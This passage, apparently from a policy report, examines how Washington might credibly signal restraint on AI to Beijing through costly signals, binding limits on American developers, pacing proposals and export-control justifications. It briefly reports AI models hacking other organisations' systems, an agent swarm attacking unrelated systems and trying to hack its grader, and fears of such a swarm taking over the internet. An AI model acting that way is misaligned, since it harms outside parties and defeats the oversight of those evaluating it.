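Low costs made the threat no more believable than no cost at all, except when X could recover the cost by keeping its word. High costs clearly made the threat more believable for every kind of cost except instalment costs, where the gain over a costless threat could have been chance. The wording alone had a large effect. Scores in the zero-cost column range from 3.11 to 4.45, although a cost of zero is the same whatever it is called, so the rows are best read separately.

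These results suggest that the small first step in Osgood's method may persuade nobody. But the participants judged a single act, and they knew that X could have paid much more. On the other hand, they were judging a threat, and people seem to be more sceptical of friendly acts. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative American sample, mobilising a small part of an army convinced participants of hostility, but removing even a large part did not convince them of friendly intentions.

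Prior beliefs also affect how people interpret costly signals. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Costly signals mostly reassured the people who needed reassurance least, which left the public more divided. If Chinese officials react similarly, an American concession would encourage those who already favour cooperation and leave the rest unmoved. The concession could still matter if those officials then won more arguments in Beijing.

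Officials also decide in groups. In a large experiment that Kertzer helped run, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed their minds less when new information arrived.

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, examined what a country loses by breaking a promise of peace. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up broke an earlier commitment. Those respondents rated China's future commitments 0.40 points less believable on a four-point scale, and the share who found them believable was 18 percentage points lower. For Japan, an American ally, the differences were only 0.16 points and 5 percentage points, and the latter was not statistically significant.

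So a government that breaks a promise loses trust, and it loses more with a rival than with a friend. That is awkward for Washington, which would mind losing its allies' trust more than losing China's, but its allies would probably be more forgiving. Learning of the broken promise also did not make participants significantly less willing to work with either government. Takei leaves open whether the prospect of losing trust would make a promise more believable in the first place.

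Stronger countries also have more difficulty getting others to believe their promises of restraint. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked Americans to imagine a confrontation in which China made a demand and promised restraint if the United States gave way. Respondents believed the promise less when China was more powerful, and more when it had kept similar promises before. The paper also describes how Mao Zedong became convinced that the United States was aggressive when American forces crossed the 38th parallel in Korea in October 1950. He disregarded later American promises of restraint.

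Almost all these participants were members of the American public. Quek cites an earlier experiment in which members of a political elite responded much like the public, but that does not show how Chinese officials would respond.

There is some evidence from China, though it concerns trade. In parallel surveys about the tariff war, researchers asked Americans and Chinese how their government should respond if the other country cut its tariffs first. Between 77 and 84 per cent of Chinese respondents approved of cutting tariffs in return, depending on how large the Chinese cut was, compared with 67 to 72 per cent of Americans. But in both countries, approval dropped sharply when the other side answered a concession with a smaller one. A president who followed Osgood's advice and kept making concessions after a poor response could lose public support.

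The *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found that Chinese respondents supported economic cooperation with the United States even though they believed it was trying to contain China's development. Suspicion of American motives therefore need not rule out a practical exchange.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

The concessions that brought quick replies were public and specific, and they came when the rival already wanted something similar. Most also gave up things the sender could do without. Gorbachev's troop cuts were the main exception, but the West was not convinced until he had given up far more.

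Nuclear powers could make such gestures because they knew roughly when they had enough weapons. A country that can still destroy its attacker after a first strike loses little by giving up some artillery shells. That is why Osgood could set a minimum capability that his concessions would leave intact. AI has no comparable minimum, because a government may fear that any further gain in ability will help its rival's economy or armed forces. A meaningful American limit would therefore require Washington to give up something it still wants, which makes the limit more informative as a signal but less likely to happen.

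Kennedy also controlled the weapons he stopped testing. Private companies train America's frontier models, so a president would need their consent or a law to make a similar concession. Beijing may not distinguish between these companies and the government as Americans do. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind. The Chinese researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. On that view, a company that races ahead can undermine a sincere government promise.

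Another problem is that AI progresses quickly. A limit on the compute used to train a model may become easy to live with in a year or two if developers learn to get the same ability from less, whereas an atmospheric nuclear test meant much the same thing in 1973 as in 1963. A slow series of small steps also needs a reasonably stable balance of power while trust builds, and the balance in AI could change greatly in the four years that Gorbachev took.

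Other countries can detect radioactive debris from atmospheric tests from far away, and they can count tanks by satellite. Much of the work on AI is closer to biological research, where the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. From outside, a data centre that serves ordinary customers looks much like one that is training a new model. If the United States slowed down and China could not look inside its data centres, Chinese officials could suspect that the work had moved out of sight, as Alibek did until he toured the American sites.

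## Binding limits on American AI developers

Washington could show restraint most directly by limiting its own AI companies, much as Kennedy and Gorbachev halted their own nuclear tests. A limit is binding if the government can punish a company that ignores it. As of December 2026, the United States has few such rules for frontier models, but several bills in Congress would create them.

Chinese state media have asked for something similar. Shortly before the talks of September 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took for Beijing's terms. According to the translation in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), CCTV wrote that Washington had to show that its rules were "equally effective against its own companies" before discussing them with China. CCTV asked whether Washington should not investigate companies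 like Anthropic, and make them accept outside audits, before asking China to restrict its models. The Center, a Washington think tank, warns against reading too much into a single post, and CCTV may only have been making a rhetorical point. But Beijing seldom describes an American action that would count in Washington's favour.

### From mandatory tests to a halt

The mildest limit requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and report serious accidents. A regulator or a state attorney general can fine a company that hides something. Complying takes some time and may embarrass the developer, but it can still sell a model with bad results unless the law also gives someone the power to stop the sale.

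Requiring approval before release gives a regulator that power, because the regulator can delay a finished model or keep it off the market. But a release rule does not restrict how a company uses the model internally, and developers increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones. This is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with less and less human help. A company waiting for a licence could therefore keep extending its lead over Chinese rivals.

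Caps restrict development itself. One kind limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Another limits how fast models may improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal "waiting period", initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future ones. It could presumably still sell the new model.

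To cap the pace of AI development, a government must first choose what to measure. Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment researcher interviewed in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), lists capabilities, the allocation of computing power, and the split of a company's resources between serving current models and developing new ones as possible measures. As of September 2026, the industry had not agreed on any of them.

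A halt would stop the development of more capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a halt led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train, so nobody could legally train such a model again. Existing models would stay in use. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep making progress under the cap.

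Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Limit | Who would enforce it | What Beijing could see without inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reports | A federal regulator or state attorneys general | Published results and accident reports |
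| Approval before release | A federal licensing office | Release dates and perhaps refusals, but not models in internal use |
| Cap on compute or pace | A regulator with access to data centres and company records | Very little, apart from rough hints such as electricity use |
| Halt | American regulators, or international inspectors under a treaty | The absence of new models, but not secret training |

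How long each limit lasts depends on its legal form. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, while repealing a statute requires both houses of Congress and usually the president's approval. But if the statute leaves the details to officials, a new Commerce Secretary may be able to loosen the limit without a repeal.

Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, each after giving six months' notice. A limit written into the text of a statute would therefore be harder for a president to undo than one set by treaty alone.

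### American law in December 2026

The Trump administration began with a voluntary scheme. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards to block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew them for all users. The government soon lifted the controls on Fable 5, but MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that it still reserved the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users. OpenAI also agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

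The Center for American Progress calls the result a secret licensing system. The administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from the framework, so they face fewer restrictions in the American market than American models do. This resembles CCTV's demand that a government bind its own companies first, but the Center is too generous in thinking that Washington has already mostly met that demand. The exemption had little to do with goodwill towards China, since the administration had considered acting against the Chinese models and held back after American technology companies objected. The administration also kept the framework secret, so it does not reassure outsiders, who cannot read it.

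On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The SI Force, a White House group, has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

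The states have gone further in law. California's statute, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028. These laws require disclosure but do little to slow companies down. A president cannot repeal them, although Congress could override them. They also reveal little about the federal government's intentions, which Beijing most wants to know.

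Congress has produced many bills but no law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared House committees during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Some bills were narrow, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In the Senate, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence outright. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of their chamber's AI bills to advance.

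By December there were three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that a bipartisan group introduced the original in July, with duties that varied by the size of the developer, and that its sponsors hoped to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it without the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn the administration's secret practice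 into public law by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model.

The strongest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grew or on the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

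The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. But it is a discussion draft, and apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, or in July 2028 if Trump signed it in January 2027. The act would allow CAISI to set bounds on growth but not require it to, so Beijing would have to wait to see whether it did.

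A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. A Chinese analyst who already suspects that American safety proposals serve American business would find some support for that view in the bill.

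### Keeping models from foreigners

The order of 12 June was the toughest measure the US government took against an American AI developer in 2026, and it cost Anthropic weeks of sales. But it was counterproductive as a signal of restraint, because it restricted foreign access to the models but not their development. A government trying to hold China back would gladly have issued the same order. Approved Americans kept access to the strongest model after foreigners lost it.

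The order may well have had a good security reason, as Anthropic's own refusal to share Mythos did. Beijing could accept this and still conclude that the order showed no willingness to give up an advantage.

A binding limit on American developers would restrict a company even if all its customers were American. The June order would not do this, but a cap on training compute would, as would a waiting period before a company could use a new model in its own research. The effect of licensing would depend on how the regulator applied it, because it could approve a model quickly for American customers and refuse it to foreign ones. If Congress passes the MONITOR Act, Chinese officials will learn more from the first few licensing decisions than from the law's text.

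A licensing law would also have to either cover or exempt Chinese models. If Chinese open-weight models needed American approval too, Beijing could see the law as a trade barrier. If they were exempt, American developers would face requirements that their Chinese competitors did not, even in the American market. Exempting them would make the law more convincing to Beijing but harder to pass.

### What a limit would cost

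A government pursuing containment loses most from a limit that shrinks the American lead, so the size of that lead matters. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He is an interested party, but his figure roughly agrees with the others. These figures compare the best models each country is known to have, but not the computing power each can use to run them.

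Revenue is harder to estimate. A company that waits for approval keeps paying for its data centres while the new model earns nothing, and its customers may go to a rival. If every American developer must wait, none loses customers to another, although some customers may switch to Chinese models. That is one reason people inside the companies prefer a common rule. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

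Some companies have slowed down anyway. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both paused training on new models and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced a longer delay on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The company wanted time to protect the trained model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No accident had prompted the delay. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*,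 Amodei called the delay "very substantial" given how close the race was.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, added the delay to its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the model, the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

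The six-week delay amounts to three days because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep looking for better training methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The delay also applies only to Anthropic. If OpenAI keeps going, the best American model may arrive on the same day it would have without the delay, leaving the country's lead over China unchanged.

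Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This wait is shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, but it has more weight in the model than the pretraining delay does.

| Measure | Median delay in the AI Futures Project's model | Share of a lead of 6–12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities | About 1% |
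| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research | 4–8% |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months, to full automation of AI research | 17–33% |

The longer waiting period would delay a later milestone, the automation of nearly all white-collar work, by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain. The figures for the 60–90-day period also assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

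Chinese developers might slow down if American developers do, although the last column of the table assumes that the Chinese would keep their present speed. American officials accuse several Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese developers do rely on American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and the United States would lose less of its lead than the table shows. That would help any American government worried about falling behind. But a government bent on containment would also give up less by adopting the limit, so the limit would be a less convincing signal.

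Investors did not treat Anthropic's announcement as a sacrifice. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after a week in which the stock had dipped below its offer price. The company did give up more than six weeks of pretraining and, according to RogerDearnaley's comment on StanislavKrym's post, was also moving a significant number of researchers from building more capable models to safety work. The announcement is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic worries about its own models, but Washington neither ordered the delay nor paid for it.

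### How much a limit would reveal

A government that wanted supremacy in AI would be very reluctant to slow its own developers. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If the same administration then limited American companies without a Chinese promise in return, it would be accepting a loss it had already described in public, and Beijing would know that Washington valued the lead it was putting at risk.

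An American limit would also be useful to China, whatever the motive behind it. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably believes the greatest danger from uncontrollable AI is an American company rushing out a new model, because the party believes it has its own companies under control. If so, Beijing would welcome the limit as protection.

A limit is a weaker signal to China if Washington might have adopted it for unrelated reasons. Jacobs defends the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Obernolte said the original FRONTIER Act would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI", which presumably did not reassure Beijing.

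Domestic reasons for passing a limit weaken the signal to Beijing, even when they are sincere. In the earlier numerical example, a containing government refused to limit its developers because it would lose 12 by doing so and gain only 10 from Beijing's trust. Suppose that after a string of hacking incidents, voters will reward any government that passes a limit, and the reward is worth 5. The containing government's loss falls to 7, less than its gain of 10, so it adopts the limit too. Beijing should therefore learn less from a law that Congress passes in the week after an AI disaster than from the same law passed in a quiet year. It should learn most from any part of a limit that goes beyond what American voters asked for.

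If the nearest Chinese company is at least six months behind, the United States could also pause for six weeks and still be ahead when it resumed. A government that wanted to contain China might accept such a short pause to calm its rival. It would probably refuse only a pause that used up much of the lead, and a government worried only about AI might refuse that too. Amodei wants to slow down but rejects a pause, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

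Even a limit that binds both countries equally can favour the leader. If American models are nine months ahead and both governments halve the pace of progress, Chinese developers will need 18 months to reach today's American level. A government that wanted to contain China could willingly sign such a deal. By contrast, a shared ceiling on capability, set above the best existing models, would let Chinese developers close the gap by reaching it.

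The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is less clear-cut. Americans could keep using their existing models, while the cap would stop China from training new ones to match them. Beijing denounced the 1963 test-ban treaty for much the same reason. But the United States would also give up its chance to pull further ahead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks.

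### Unilateral, conditional and temporary limits

Washington could also offer to slow down only if China does. This would protect the American lead, and most American politicians would find it easier to defend than a limit on American companies alone. But the United States gives up nothing until China accepts. A government trying to contain China could make the offer expecting China to refuse, and then blame China for the race.

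Other plans ask the United States to slow down while using the law to hold China back. Amodei's September essay and his second essay both do this. The second calls for talks with China on AI safety together with firm export controls, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that it supports three bills intended to restrain China. As in the earlier example, tighter controls would restore the lead that the United States gave up by accepting a limit, so adopting the plan would not rule out containment as the motive.

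The AI Futures Project would have the United States act first. Lifland wants it to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate an international slowdown. A pause would be a much larger sacrifice than a six-week delay. But if the talks failed because Beijing seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down in the meantime. Beijing would believe that Washington feared superintelligence, but it could also read this fallback plan and might still see the talks as an ultimatum.

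MacCarthy and Schonander favour "parallel" steps, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would adopt the safety measures it thinks right for its own reasons and tell the other what it is doing, without making its measures depend on the other's. This avoids any hint of a threat, and nobody could mistake the American measures for a bargaining trick. The weakness, as with every limit Washington adopts for domestic reasons, is that Beijing learns mainly what Americans fear.

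A government could also combine the approaches by limiting its own developers immediately and unconditionally for a fixed period, then extending the limit if China adopted something comparable. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests was close to this. The table applies the four tests to the main forms of limit, assuming that Congress passes each one.

| Test | Open-ended unilateral limit | Limit conditional on China | Unilateral limit for a fixed term |
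|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | American developers, and the politicians who vote for it | Nobody until China agrees, then both countries | American developers, and the politicians who vote for it |
| Would a containing government pay too? | Probably not, if the limit is strict | Yes, because the offer is free | Only if the term or the limit is too slight to shrink the lead much |
| Can China observe it? | The law, but not compliance | The offer, and compliance only with inspections | The law, but not compliance |
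| How easily can Washington reverse it? | Congress must repeal it | Washington can say that China broke its side | Congress must repeal it, but it expires anyway |

The open-ended limit would be the most convincing signal if Washington adopted it, but a government worried only about AI might refuse because it could not be sure that China would ever follow. The signal is useless if no sincere government will send it. A fixed term caps that risk. It passes the four tests best overall, as long as the limit shrinks the lead noticeably and lasts too long for a government seeking containment to wait it out.

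A law might, for example, impose the 60–90-day waiting period on every American developer for two years. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, this would use up between a sixth and a third of the American lead by the time AI could do AI research unaided. A government that values the lead would mind losing that much, but the loss would not put China ahead. Congress would have to write the period into the statute instead of leaving it to CAISI, start it soon after passage, and keep new restrictions on China out of the same bill. None of the three current proposals does all of this. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, but its 18-month wait is longer than most estimates of the whole American lead.

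Such a law would still only partly reassure Beijing. A government pursuing containment might give up a third of its lead to gain China's trust, if that trust were valuable enough. Chinese officials also couldn't see whether a company was observing the waiting period. Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators with roughly the access its employees have, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators in every frontier developer. Beijing could read their findings if they published them. But the evaluators would work for Americans, and Singer, Leicht's colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, warns that the science of checking such claims is still young.

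## Keeping safety arguments out of export-control justifications

A government that will not limit its own developers could still try to keep its chip controls from discrediting its safety proposals. It could justify the controls on other grounds, such as military use, and discuss AI accidents with China in a separate forum. For the US government, this would be a much smaller sacrifice than making American companies wait. It has already done part of this, since loss of control over AI has never been one of its main reasons for restricting chips, but the Chinese government is suspicious of the controls anyway.

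### The reasons for the chip rules, 2022–2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues American chip controls and explains its reasons when it publishes a rule. In its notice for the first big package, BIS (2022) wrote that advanced chips and supercomputers could aid weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. It put most weight on the armed forces, and wanted to stop China from buying or making "certain high-end chips used in military applications" (quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls*, 2022). BIS was concerned that AI could improve weapons, military planning and surveillance, and did not argue that China might lose control of it.

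In October 2023 BIS tightened the thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had altered to stay within the earlier limits. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the update kept a "clear focus on military applications". Two weeks later Biden signed an order on AI safety that did mention loss of control. It made American developers report on powerful models, including any that might evade human control through deception.

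The Biden administration therefore had one policy on China's access to chips and another on dangerous AI at home, each with its own justification. Xi still complained to Biden about containment two weeks after the safety order. This was the closest thing to a real test of separate justifications, and the result is discouraging, although no wording was likely to please Xi when the controls had just become stricter.

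The reasons for the January 2025 diffusion rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, were more mixed. According to the trade bulletin *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" and give access to buyers who accepted "safety and security mitigations". Those mitigations mostly protected chips and models against theft and diversion. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* notes that BIS also controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models.

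In a single fact sheet, the White House defended the diffusion rule by warning of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and said the world's AI should run "on American rails". A Chinese official could see from this that the rule was meant to protect American market share as well as prevent misuse. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

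The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened its policy on some chip sales to China in January 2026, but in November the bureau tightened the rules on renting chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

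The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost roughly $24 million in 2025. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model on which it built R1. 760 similar chips could train V3 in about five months. The threshold is therefore far below the scale of frontier training in 2026.

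A data centre cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across linked sites. Centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts companies with American parents that meet reporting requirements. Other provisions make it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign factories. BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule at the same time, including the control on model weights.

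BIS gives mainly military and intelligence reasons for the controls. It warns that the computing power could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, carry out cyber-espionage and cyberattacks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. Its list does not include AI escaping control. This is easy to miss because BIS calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order that changed the official term. BIS uses the term for ordinary AI chips and models, while researchers who worry about loss of control have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

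The restriction is wider than the reasons for it. BIS wants to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models on American chips, whether or not the models have a military use. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". A Chinese company training a general-purpose chatbot is not exempt, although BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

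| Reason | Where the US government has used it |
|---|---|
| Military or intelligence use | All four rules |
| Weapons of mass destruction | All four rules |
| Human rights abuses | The 2022 rule, and the White House's defence of the 2025 rule |
| Misuse by others | The 2025 rule, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models |
| Loss of control | Biden's 2023 order on American developers, but not a main reason for any of the chip rules |
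| Economic or technological lead | Speeches such as Sullivan's, and the White House's defence of the 2025 rule |

Officials rarely formally justify export controls by citing America's technological lead. But BIS's mission statement, printed under its announcement of the November rule, includes promoting "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership".

### Who connects chip controls with AI safety

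The US government came closest to using export controls for AI safety in June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the restrictions were meant to keep infrastructure safe. The government lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video caption accompanying Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026). A safety regulator would act the same way, but the order covered models rather than chips, and the danger was misuse by foreigners.

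The argument that chip controls make AI development itself safer comes mainly from companies and commentators, especially Anthropic. In January 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, listed chip controls alongside safety research and transparency rules as remedies for the dangers of AI (Semafor, *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*). In July Anthropic called for tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

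Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, so a reader in Beijing can easily attribute its position to self-interest. Its views also matter more there than they might in Washington, because Chinese observers often treat American AI companies as arms of the state.

### Amodei's September essay and the Chinese replies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) shows how safety arguments and export-control justifications become mixed. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI systems increasingly helped to build their successors. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults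 could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models do show such behaviour. He wrote that if a slowdown delayed critical levels of AI capability by a year or two, researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. He promised that the United States would not lose its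 lead by limiting the pace.

He relied on the measures against China to protect that lead, and he asked for a crackdown on distillation in addition to the limits on chips and remote access. But he also wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation.

China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. He said all parties should work together. The response was fairly restrained, and Guo did not reject the idea of slowing down.

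The commerce ministry's harsher comments answered an American security advisory that accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Stan presents them as a reply to the essay, but the ministry made them on 9 September, three days before Amodei published it. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson calls the advisory's accusation further proof that Washington seeks "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power.

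The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), goes further. China's commerce ministry objected that American security agencies had tied the interests of particular companies to national security. It suspected the agencies of supporting the terms under which some American AI companies refuse service to whole countries. The ministry also threatened countermeasures, while repeating that China was willing to discuss AI risks as an equal.

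The Chinese government had already objected to the mixing of security with commercial interests before it saw Amodei's essay, which gave it a much better example of that mixing.

Global Times interviewed three Chinese specialists about the essay. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, thought Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest, since cheap Chinese open-weight models compete with its closed ones.

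Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, objected that the essay put AI safety, national security and business in the same framework. He said an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", and is worth more to investors, if it persuades people that its product will decide the fate of civilisation. But he also wanted people to take the long-term risks seriously.

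Keeping safety arguments out of the case for chip controls would at least partly answer Xiang's complaint. It would do little to answer Xiao's, because Anthropic would gain from the controls whatever reason Washington gave for them.

The Straits Times reported that the newspaper's editorial used Amodei's fear of runaway AI against him, arguing that excluding China from global AI innovation would increase the risk of loss of control. This was partly a debating point, but it shows that official media can discuss the danger without treating it as an American invention.

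Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, described the problem from Beijing's side in the ABC News article. If Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

The essay's language made matters worse. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". But a politer essay with the same measures would still have proposed to slow China down.

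### What separation would involve

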